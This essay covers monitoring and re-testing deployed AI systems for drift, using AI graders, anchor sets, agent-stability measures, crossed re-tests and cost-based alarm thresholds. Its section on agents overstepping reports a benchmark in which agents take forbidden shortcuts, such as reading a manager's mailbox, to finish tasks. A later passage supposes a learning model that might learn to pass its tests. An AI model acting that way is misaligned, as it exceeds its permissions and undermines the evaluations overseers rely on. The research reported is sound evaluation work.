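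Staff can avoid this bias by checking a random sample of decisions, but that sample may contain few cases from a small group, and Leest and colleagues point out that overall measures often hide failures in such groups. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell on a single topic, and an expensive AI grader took the place of human checkers. Separate monitors for each topic detected the problem, but one overall monitor never did, even with 30 per cent of items checked. Each topic monitor needs a stricter threshold to limit the total number of false alarms. The retailer could also check a larger share of its complex requests, as long as it gives each one correspondingly less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

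Human checkers disagree too. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) found that across 36,464 submissions to a machine-learning conference, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Trained graders with a detailed rubric can agree far more closely. In the essays that *LLM Judges as Raters* examines, the average scores of two trained people differed by about 1 per cent of the scale. An operator should have two people check some of the same decisions to learn how much of an apparent change could come from differences between its checkers.

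### Correcting an AI grader with a human-checked sample

*Prediction-powered* methods can combine a small human-checked sample with a large number of verdicts from an AI grader, which aren't themselves checked results. The operator first calculates the error rate from the grader's verdicts, then uses the human-checked cases to estimate how far off the grader is.

Suppose the grader examines 10,000 refund decisions and marks 9 per cent as errors. Staff and the grader then both check another 500. The grader marks 50 as errors and staff mark 40, so the grader overstates the error rate by 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 9 − 2, or 7 per cent. If the two disagree on only 14 of the 500 decisions, the margin of error is about 1.6 points. The 500 human checks alone would give a margin of about 2.4 points, and staff would have to check roughly 1,160 decisions to reduce it to 1.6.

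Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build this correction into the test for harmful shift. For each period, they estimate the error rate as

$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \eta f_i\right),$$

where $f$ is the grader's verdict and $y$ the human one, with 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the $N$ outputs that only the grader examines, and the second covers the $n$ that people check as well. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. At 1, it gives the calculation above, and at 0, it ignores the grader. The estimate is correct on average for any weight, provided the operator sets the weight using earlier data only.

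The guarantee on false alarms holds however bad the grader is. A poor grader delays detection by making the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias the estimate. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 method by Schirmer and colleagues, which needs no checked results after deployment but relies on assumptions about the error rates of the model that fills in the missing answers. Those assumptions are hard to verify without checked results.

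The human sample has to be recent. Suppose the supplier updates the grader, and the new version marks 14 per cent of the same decisions as errors. If the retailer reuses the old correction of 2 points, it gets an error rate of 12 per cent and investigates an assistant that hasn't changed. If it runs the new grader on the 500 human-checked decisions, it might find that the grader marks 14 per cent of them as errors, 6 points more than the human checkers did. The corrected estimate would then be 8 per cent, within about a percentage point of the old one.

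### When the grader changes

Changes this large are common. Guo had 20 recent models review papers under consideration for a 2027 conference. In a random sample of 183, the share of papers on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. On 60 papers, it was 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. Rerunning the same version moved at most five of the roughly two dozen papers in the main sample, so chance doesn't explain the shift. Telling the models that about 30 per cent of papers are accepted didn't close the gap between the two Opus versions, which was then 79 points.

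The two Opus versions broadly agreed on which of 57 papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings. Opus 5.5 listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper as Opus 4.6, and another model judged that the text supported 83 per cent of them, against 87 per cent for Opus 4.6. So the newer graders were not simply worse, but an operator with a fixed pass mark would have concluded that the quality of the papers had fallen sharply.

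Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three updates to open models that scored research proposals. One Qwen update made the scores more lenient but mostly kept the order of the proposals, so an operator can correct for it by adjusting the scale. If an update changes the order, adjusting the scale won't restore it, and the operator has to score the old items again. An update to Mistral-Small had a worse effect, because the new version gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Zhang and Yang recommend not using such a grader for that task. To tell these cases apart before a new version goes into use, they propose about 200 trial gradings of items of known quality.

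In *LLM Judges as Raters*, recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the 133-point shift between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on a 1,000-point scale. Recalibration did not make the grader reliable on individual essays. For one harsh model at a pass mark of 600, it cut wrongly failed essays from 56 to 10 per cent of all essays but raised wrongly passed essays from 1 to 16 per cent. Scoring each essay several times and averaging the results made the scores steadier but no more accurate.

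An operator can watch for changes in a grader with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of outputs with human verdicts that the current grader re-scores at intervals. Because the outputs and verdicts stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human verdicts must come from the grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, re-scoring 20 essays gave at least 86 per cent power to detect four of five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

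Li runs one betting test on the anchor set and another on the live scores. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or soon after the live one, the operator should suspect the grader. Li switched the grader of a set of assistant replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one anchor re-scored for every five live items, the test detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 live items. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 live items, it did so in only four. On a second dataset, the larger anchor set detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. The arrangement cost about 64 per cent as much as having the stronger grader score every item.

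Using too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than missing a change. When Li simulated a grader suddenly becoming harsher, the live scores fell and set off their alarm long before the smaller anchor set registered the change. In 48 of 60 runs, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system, which could have led an operator to withdraw a version that was working well. With the larger anchor set, the method attributed the drop to the grader in every run.

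The human verdicts can also go out of date. If the retailer cuts its return period to 30 days and gives the grader the new policy, the grader will start to mark day-45 approvals in the anchor set as errors. The old verdicts still list those approvals as correct, so the anchor alarm will signal a grader fault even though the grader is applying the policy properly. After any rule change, staff have to review the anchor verdicts before using them to judge the grader.

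## What is different when the system is an agent that works for long periods?

Up to now, the refund assistant has decided each request separately, so a mistake about one customer has not affected the next. Suppose the retailer turns it into an agent that works through a day's queue by itself, looking up orders, writing to couriers, issuing refunds and keeping notes for later. Each step now depends on earlier steps, on notes from previous weeks, and on websites and software that other companies control.

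Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins the result, the agent completes 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes will do better than this, and agents whose early mistakes cause later ones may do worse. A score on short tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on long ones, and the description of the capability envelope should include run length.

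An agent's performance can decline within one run or over weeks of use. Suppose the retailer's staff check decisions from the beginning and end of the agent's sessions, at launch and again ten weeks later.

| | First 20 requests of a session | Requests after the 200th |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% correct | 86% correct |
| Ten weeks later | 89% correct | 80% correct |

The agent loses 9 points within a session, and restarting it more often should recover much of that. A restart won't recover the 6 points lost over ten weeks, because fresh sessions are worse too. Something that outlasts a session has changed, such as the model, the stored notes, a courier's website or the refund policy, so the retailer has to test the agent again. A single monthly average would mix the two losses, and would also fall if staff let sessions run longer.

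### Early errors that later steps build on

In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) describes seven ways agents fail in continuous use. In one case, a system had to identify a client from partial details and picked a near-duplicate record. The next steps fetched the wrong client's profile and applied the risk rules to it. Every step passed its own check, and the fault took several days to find.

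Pandey's framework, PAEF, scores five aspects of a running system: how uncertainty carries over from step to step, how often tools return incomplete data, how varied the outputs are, whether explanations match what drives the decisions, and whether the same request gets the same decision through different channels. In one experiment, the share of tool replies that were incomplete rose from 4 to 58 per cent over four stages, while accuracy fell only from 87 to 84 per cent. PAEF flagged the problem at the second stage, when 22 per cent of replies were incomplete. In another experiment, confidence was 0.31 at the first of five steps and averaged 0.875 over the other four, and PAEF flagged that the later confidence rested on an uncertain first step.

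This is weak evidence that the framework works in practice. Pandey generated the data for all four experiments, including the accuracy figures that barely moved, and lists "No production data" among the limitations. The uncertainty check would also have missed the misidentified client, because it looks for low-confidence steps and the system chose the wrong record with high confidence. The paper also reports a score of 0.46 for the five-step example, but PAEF's formula gives about 0.32. Recording whether each tool reply was complete, partial or failed is the simplest part of the framework and may be the most useful, because it lets an operator discover that an agent has been working with missing data.

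### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an index of how far a group of cooperating agents has moved from its early behaviour. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability, form four groups:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,R + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,A + 0.20\,B.$$

$R$ averages three measures of response consistency, $T$ covers tool use, $A$ covers coordination between agents, and $B$ covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The index uses windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. With these weights, it can miss a drastic change. If an agent's tool use changed so completely that $T$ fell to 0 while the other three components stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and would not signal drift.

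Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems completed 50.6 per cent of tasks, against 87.3 per cent for stable ones. Rath also claims that tests of fewer than 50 turns detect only 25 per cent of the cases in which drift eventually occurs.

All of these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents, and the 3 to 18 months that the workflows cover are also simulated. The paper gives no separate experiment or table for the 25 per cent claim. The claim may only restate the simulated onset times, a quarter of which fell within the first 52 interactions. It depends on how Rath set up the simulation, so an operator can't use it to decide how long a test should be. The reported link between drift and human intervention is partly circular, because the index counts interventions.

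It is reasonable to worry that an agent will get worse the longer it works, because its record of its work fills up with irrelevant material and its earlier outputs become inputs to later steps. Agents sometimes do get worse during a session, as Claude Code did when a bug kept deleting its earlier reasoning. But an operator can't infer from this how common such declines are or when they begin.

### Interrupting a run that is going wrong

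The evidence for stepping in during a run is better because it comes from real agents working on benchmark tasks. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that encodes a programming agent's steps as a graph. Each distinct action or thought is a node, and arrows connect the nodes in the order the agent reached them. An arrow back to an earlier node means the agent is repeating itself. LivePlan also summarises the run as a sequence of phases, such as searching the code, reproducing the bug, editing and validating.

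Before each action takes effect, fixed rules check these records for ten patterns. Five of them, including looping and submitting a fix without validating it, can block the action. The other five, such as a very long search, may be justified, so the agent continues but receives either a standard message or advice from a second language model. That model never judges whether the run is in trouble, because a model asked for advice might invent a problem to solve.

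The table gives the share of Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro that each agent solved.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The advising model was stronger than the agent's own, so part of the gain comes from its greater programming ability. The fairer comparison is with agents that received advice from the same model every five steps, and LivePlan added between 2 and 5 percentage points over those. The best of the three agents gained least over working alone. Today's leading models are stronger still, so they may gain less.

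Another remedy is to return the agent to an earlier point. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) explains when this is enough. If the agent has only read things and the cause was a temporary error, it can go back and try again. If the cause is still there, such as a misleading document in a mailbox, the agent will encounter it again and needs a warning. If the agent has changed anything outside itself, for example by paying a refund to the wrong customer, a reset clears its record of the change but doesn't undo it. The paper's system passes such cases to a person.

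### Completing the task by overstepping

An agent may also finish its task by doing things it has no permission to do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 648 tasks, each of which has a permitted but laborious route and a tempting shortcut that the agent is not allowed to take. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail, without any attacker prompting it to. Software compares the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones, and a language model judges whether the agent completed the task.

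The benchmark covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. The more capable models overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92 per cent of its runs, but only 40 per cent were completed without overstepping. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3 per cent of runs, mainly because it got little done. It completed the task in 27 per cent of runs. For 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without any violation, so the shortcuts were mostly avoidable.

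Cao and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They normally accepted a task only if agents took a forbidden step in at least two of eight trial runs, which raises the measured rates of overstepping. In an audit of 20 tasks, people judged the permitted route to be feasible in only 70 per cent of them.

The researchers call this "authorization drift", but it can happen without anything changing over time. Agents mostly overstepped early in a run, by collecting too much data, and each model's rate of overstepping hardly varied across repeated runs. A test that counts every completed task as a success therefore misses the problem from the start, and a retailer could find it before launch by passing only completed tasks in which the agent stayed within its permissions.

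### When websites, tools and libraries change

An agent that runs for weeks can lose competence because someone redesigns a website it uses. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs, most of them based on different eras of the web. The 231 goals and the underlying data stayed the same, and people completed about 97 per cent of tasks in every design. One small Qwen model, working from screenshots with labelled buttons, completed between 2.6 and 21.4 per cent, depending on the design. When it read the pages' code instead, it completed between 20.4 and 27.8 per cent.

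Training on a single design made agents worse at handling a different one. A second small Qwen model initially completed 22.0 per cent of tasks on the oldest design and 18.8 per cent on the fifth, which resembles today's websites. After training on the oldest design alone, it completed 23.0 per cent on that design but only 9.7 per cent on the fifth. An operator who tested it only on the oldest design would have seen a slight improvement and missed the decline. Training on the first five designs together raised its score on the sixth, which it had not seen, from 23.0 to 29.7 per cent. All of these agents used small open models, so the size of the losses may not carry over to stronger ones.

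Agents also depend on written descriptions of their tools. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed these descriptions without changing what the tools did. On 300 tasks, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 76.3 to 71.3 per cent. Adding one tool that looked similar to the right one lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on its own, while renaming and reordering the tools' inputs lowered it by 0.7 points. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini fell from 86.5 to 84.0 per cent on other tasks with heavier changes. The researchers designed the changes, but nine of the 11 real changelog entries they checked were similar. For the retailer, this suggests that adding a "store credit" tool next to the refund tool is riskier than renaming a field.

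Most of these failures were easy to detect. In the main run, the agent failed 22 tasks that it had completed before the change. In 20 of them, it had made an invalid or incomplete call that ordinary software can reject. Sending the error back to the model fixed 19 of the 22.

Changes in software libraries can be harder to notice. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. One made Python's function for adding numbers more accurate, so new totals no longer matched those in stored ledgers, and no error appeared. When the researchers examined possible repairs to the affected programs, a check with typical inputs let through 41 per cent of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, which they wrote from the release note, cut this to 6.5 per cent.

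The extra input helped less when the low-cost model GPT-5.6-luna wrote whole programs. The model wrote few wrong programs, but the share of them that went undetected fell only from 71 to 48 per cent. The result still matters for re-testing, because a system that an update has broken can easily pass a fixed set of ordinary test cases. An operator should therefore read the notice of the change and add cases aimed at it.

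Tools sometimes change without notice. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 live servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools gave different results, although every server still reported its original version number. Some differences are expected, since a tool that reports current conditions should give new readings, but an operator who records only version numbers would miss the others. Web pages can also change during a single step. In a test from *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a code on a page changed from 5858 to 2860 while the agent was reasoning, and the agent entered the old code.

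The test may also go out of date. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports problems in roughly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Some came from faults in the test environment and others from changes in the tasks over time. If an agent scores lower on a re-test, the operator should therefore re-run the version of the agent that originally passed to check whether the test has changed, as an engineer would with a single failed case.

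### What an agent remembers

Stored memory can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's private habits, then a professional task to which those habits were irrelevant. In one scenario, the notes mention that the user skims novels, and the agent then chooses a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. The models moved 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings to a worse value with such notes, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral notes.

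These are worst cases, because the researchers refined each of the 105 scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. They also swapped in notes from other scenarios about the same kind of habit, which removed any shared wording. After the swap, 85 per cent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4, so similar wording explains only part of it.

Two customers of the same product can therefore have agents that behave differently, and the results of a test run with an empty memory may not apply to either agent after six months. To check whether memory caused a decline, an operator can run the same tasks with a copy of the current memory and again with the memory from the original test. If the errors appear only with the current memory, removing the faulty notes may be enough, though the operator should then repeat the test.

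Memory can also preserve procedures that no longer work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent's stored records of how to use a tool become invalid when the tool's interface changes, and that few systems check for this. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six successive versions of a large tool catalogue, with every task remaining possible throughout. Methods for learning skills from past tasks helped at first, but the advantage did not consistently last as the catalogue changed. The best agent completed only 42.3 per cent of tasks, mainly because the tasks were hard, so this figure doesn't measure how much the changes reduced performance.

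Deleting every stored procedure after any change would be wasteful. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes that a change should count as drift only if it breaks something the procedure relies on. A courier's new logo doesn't affect the retailer's agent, but a new format for tracking numbers might. An agent can also check its saved procedures as it uses them. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) describes a system in which each saved web routine has conditions that must hold before and after it runs. If a condition fails, the agent stops using the routine and makes a new plan.

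### Systems that learn in use

In *continual learning*, the model's weights change while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluations of such a system go out of date. At present, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, so users get the same model that the evaluators tested. In the essay's hypothetical example, the weights of a programming assistant called CodeBot change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so six months later people are using a model that nobody has tested.

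This could make CodeBot less safe without anyone attacking it. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less. Its learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights that it keeps updating. Constant testing would only partly help, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it if it goes further. It admits that nobody has fully developed such limits.

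The argument is mostly about future systems, since the initiative concedes that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models. Current language models are largely static because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). The essay also distinguishes sharply between changing weights and storing memories, because an operator can delete a harmful document. That makes repairs easier, but the results of Dabas and colleagues suggest that a system can move away from its tested behaviour through memory alone, so part of the problem already exists.

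The strongest objection is that freezing a system doesn't keep it safe either. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed systems, points out that as the world changes, a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to intervene. The evidence on websites and tools supports this objection, which weakens any case for banning learning in use. But test results for learning systems still expire, and the objection implies that results for frozen systems do too, though for a different reason. When a frozen system gets worse, the cause is easier to find because engineers can rule out a change in the weights. With a learning system, they can do that only if someone has saved earlier copies.

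Developers could also let a copy of the system learn, then test each update before releasing it to customers. Continual learning would then produce a series of fixed versions, each with its own test result. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends a process of this kind, with a fixed set of test scenarios, gradual release and a saved version to return to. Testing each update slows learning. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) warns that a test that rejects every update will let through no harmful ones, but the system will learn nothing. Operators should therefore also measure how many useful updates the test rejects.

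## What should happen after an alarm?

After an alarm, the operator has to decide what to do before knowing what has changed, or whether anything has. A sound response has five steps: confirm the signal, limit the system's use in the meantime, find the cause, re-test whatever the cause puts in doubt, and then restore, narrow or withdraw the claim that the system is competent. Skipping steps is risky. For example, a retailer that replaces its refund assistant before finding the cause may discard a working system and still have the broken data feed that produced the errors.

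### Confirming the signal and limiting use

Every alarm rule sometimes gives false alarms by chance, so staff should first check a fresh sample of decisions. The results that set off the alarm can't confirm it, because they may have been unusually bad by chance. Suppose the assistant normally gets 95 per cent of decisions right and the retailer fears a fall to 87. Staff check 100 new, randomly chosen decisions and go on to the next step if at least nine are wrong. An unchanged assistant would make that many errors about 6 per cent of the time, and one that had fallen to 87 per cent would do so more than 90 per cent of the time.

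Staff should also check whether the data are sound, because a recording fault can look like a change in customers' behaviour. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates both for a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. In one case customers really listened less, and in the other a failed link between two database tables filled activity counts with zeros.

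The researchers then tried to estimate the model's F1 score without knowing who had cancelled. A standard method that assumes the customers have changed was off by only 0.01 when they had. When the link had failed for half the records, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming nothing had happened. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.41 when the customers had changed and by 0.05 when the link had failed.

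Errors continue while staff investigate, so the retailer has reason to limit the assistant's use. If only complex requests are suspect, the retailer can send those to staff. If nobody knows which requests are affected, staff can decide all of them while the assistant runs in the background. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment and describes it as a way to test a medical model locally before anyone acts on its outputs. Silent deployment is just as useful for a suspect system, because the retailer can keep collecting evidence without exposing customers to the assistant's errors.

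### The crossed re-test

To find out whether the system or its environment has changed, the operator can run the old and new versions of the system on both old and new tasks. In each row of this table, the new version gets 87 per cent of today's requests right, so the operator can't tell the causes apart from that figure alone.

| Likely cause | Old system, old tasks | New system, old tasks | Old system, new tasks | New system, new tasks |
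|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 95% | 95% | 87% | 87% |
| System | 95% | 87% | 95% | 87% |
| New system is weak only on new tasks | 95% | 95% | 95% | 87% |

If both versions score 95 per cent on old tasks and 87 on new ones, replacing the new version with the old one will not help. If the old version scores 95 on the old tasks and the new version scores 87 on the same tasks, the update caused the drop, and restoring the old version will probably help. All four combinations are needed because, in the case in the last row, re-running only the old test would wrongly clear the new version. About 200 tasks in each set are enough to detect a difference of this size, by the sample-size formula for comparing two scores.

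The old system's score on old tasks is a control. If it is no longer 95 per cent, the test, the grader or the surroundings have changed, and the operator has to sort that out first. If all four scores are 95 per cent but live accuracy is 87, the cause is something the re-test leaves out, such as an order database that times out at busy hours. A broken data feed can also look like an environment shift. If recent records lack purchase dates, both versions will do badly on them even though customers' requests have not changed. Staff should therefore rebuild some of the new cases from the original orders.

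Sometimes both the system and the tasks have changed. Suppose the old version scores 95 per cent on old tasks and 90 on new ones, and the new version scores 92 and 82. The update lowers the score by 3 points on old tasks but 8 on new ones, so its share of the 13-point fall depends on which change we count first. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide a loss among several shifts in the data that happen at once. They use the *Shapley value*, which averages each shift's effect over every possible order. By this method, the update accounts for (3 + 8)/2, or 5.5 points, and the change in tasks for (5 + 10)/2, or 7.5 points.

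A loss that comes from the environment can be divided further. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate three parts: an increase in harder but familiar cases, a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers, and poor performance on rare or unseen cases. On the refund desk, these would be an increase in complex requests, a new return policy, and requests about furniture. Each needs a different repair.

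The crossed re-test requires the old version, which a provider may have withdrawn. The operator can still detect a loss on the old tasks by running the new version's answers and the old version's saved answers through the current grader. But without the old version's score on the new tasks, the operator can't distinguish the first and third rows of the table. Testing a third model that has not changed can help. If it also does worse on the new tasks, they are probably harder for any system. An operator who still can't tell what caused the lower scores should treat the new version as untested on the new tasks.

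After a rule shift, the old test's answers are out of date, so an assistant that still follows the 60-day policy scores 95.2 per cent on it. If the retailer then adds the 30-day limit to the prompt and the assistant starts refusing day-45 returns, its score falls to 85.2 per cent, and the repair looks like a failure. Staff have to re-score the old cases under the new policy, which gives the repaired assistant 95.2 per cent and the unrepaired one 85.2 per cent. They should also keep the original answers, since approvals that followed the 60-day policy were right at the time.

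Medicine has had the same problem. Guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

### Re-testing and deciding

The cause of the alarm determines how much to re-test. A new model can change any behaviour, so the operator needs to rerun the whole competence evaluation. A new return limit mainly affects requests near the limit, so staff can test those heavily and the rest lightly. If the mix of requests has changed but the scores for each type still hold, the operator can recalculate the overall score and confirm it with a small live sample. If the alarm exposed a gap in the original evaluation, staff need to add new cases to cover it.

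The re-test also has to measure what people rely on. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes nine years of data on models that predict acute kidney injury. Such models can keep ranking patients correctly while their predicted probabilities drift from the true risks. A hospital that treats everyone above a 20 per cent risk would then be misled, even if the model passed a test of ranking.

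The operator should restore the claim of competence only if new evidence supports it. Suppose the accepted level is 90 per cent and the repaired assistant gets 460 of 500 decisions right, or 92 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 89.6 to 94.4, so the true rate could still be below the accepted level. The same percentage on 1,000 decisions would put the lower end at 90.3. It is reasonable to rely on the old result until evidence counts against it. Once an alarm is confirmed, that result no longer supports the claim, so it is not enough that a new test fails to show the assistant is still below the accepted level.

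Narrowing what the assistant is used for is often the best outcome. If it is still reliable on routine requests but not on complex ones, the retailer can keep it for routine requests and change the record to say so. Withdrawing the assistant is appropriate when nobody can tell in advance which requests it will get wrong, or when it isn't reliable enough even on the requests it would keep.

### Robots that reassess themselves

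Roboticists have automated part of this response. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, describe a robot that makes a cheap check continually and an expensive one only when the cheap check gives it reason to. It works as follows:

1. Before setting out, the robot runs many simulations of the task in its *world model*, a simulator of itself and its surroundings. The results give a chance of success and a prediction of what the robot should observe at each moment.
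2. During the task, it compares each observation $e$ with the prediction $p$ by calculating a *surprise index*, the total probability of everything less likely than what it observed:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{e'\,:\,p(e') < p(e)} p(e').$$

3. If the index for any monitored quantity falls below a threshold $\delta$, the robot runs new simulations from its current position, using what it now knows, and reports a new chance of success.

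Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the robot expects to see no craters with probability 0.70, one with 0.20, two with 0.07 and three with 0.03. If it sees one, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, which is above the threshold, so it carries on. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, which is below the threshold, so it reassesses.

In the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot had to reach one of three delivery points on a grid with craters and dust. When the obstacles stayed put, reassessing made no difference compared with assessing once at the start. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, the robot that could reassess and choose another destination completed significantly more of its 100 deliveries. In a separate test, the robot's confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them. A rise is also useful to an operator because it may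 justify giving the robot more freedom.

The team's later study, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, measured how long self-assessment takes. Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average and each full reassessment 46 seconds, in a task that allowed 60 seconds of driving. Across seven thresholds, more sensitive settings estimated the chance of success more accurately but took more time. On a real wheeled robot, unexpected sandbags and a cardboard box both lowered the measure of agreement between prediction and observation, as they had in simulation.

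The researchers also ran ten demonstrations with a human supervisor. When a box blocked its path, the robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it round the box and handed back control. After another assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The demonstrations therefore covered the whole cycle of limiting use, re-testing and restoring use. But the supervisor was the study's first author, and the box carried markers that made it easy to detect, so the demonstrations don't show how well ordinary operators would manage.

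The method depends on the world model, and the 2023 robot had an almost perfect one that lacked only the new obstacles. A simulator that treats a concrete block like a cardboard box will give a confident but wrong forecast. The forecast also comes from the robot's own model, so it can't replace checked results. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines competence by a standard that an outside evaluator sets, and lists other things a robot would need to assess, including whether it has understood what the user wants. A robot that has misunderstood the destination may drive smoothly to the wrong address without anything departing from its forecast.

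### Setting the threshold by cost

The later study suggests that a rover on Mars should reassess at small surprises, while a food delivery robot should tolerate more to avoid delays. The same reasoning applies to any alarm. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, $L$ the loss from carrying on with a faulty system, and $C$ the cost of re-testing and interruption, then re-testing is worthwhile when

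$$pL > C.$$

Suppose a fall from 95 to 87 per cent adds 80 wrong decisions a day at the refund desk, each costing £15. If the next scheduled test is 30 days away on average, an undetected fall costs 80 × £15 × 30, or £36,000. A re-test costs £4,000, made up of £1,500 to check 500 decisions and £2,500 for staff to handle requests meanwhile. The retailer should re-test if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 4,000/36,000, or 11 per cent.

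The next table compares three thresholds over a year with one harmful change. It assumes that the monitor has one chance to detect the change and that a re-test always leads to an immediate repair.

| Threshold | Chance of detecting the change | False alarms | Cost of re-tests | Expected loss from a missed change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 10 | £43,800 | £1,800 | £45,600 |
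| Middle | 80% | 2.5 | £13,200 | £7,200 | £20,400 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.5 | £4,000 | £18,000 | £22,000 |

With no monitor, the expected loss is £36,000, so the sensitive setting is worse than having no monitor. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real, which is below the 11 per cent needed to justify a re-test. If each wrong decision cost £150 instead of £15, the sensitive setting would be the cheapest of the three.

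The sensitive setting costs less if staff confirm each alarm with a small check before ordering a full re-test. If they check 100 decisions for £300 after every alarm and order the re-test only when they find nine errors, the setting costs about £14,000 a year, less than any option in the table. The robot saves time in the same way, by using a very fast check to decide when to run a slow one.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, found that methods which ignore cost and retrain a model whenever its data shifts worked well when retraining was cheap, but recommended it far too often when it was expensive. Their own method forecasts how the current model and a retrained one would perform, allows for uncertainty in the forecasts, and weighs the gain against the cost. It did better than the existing methods on seven datasets. Retraining is a bigger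 step than re-testing, but a drift alarm is not a good reason to do either until someone has estimated the stakes.

### Alarm fatigue

These calculations assume that staff take the tenth false alarm as seriously as the first. But *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports that repeated alerts that require no action lead some teams to ignore or switch off their monitoring.

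Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often false alarms could occur by running common drift tests for 30 simulated days on census data that had not changed. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, gave almost no false alarms but also missed nearly every real shift that Singh introduced. The detailed counts for the strict and ordinary versions of each test are identical, which casts doubt on Singh's conclusion that stricter thresholds cut false alarms.

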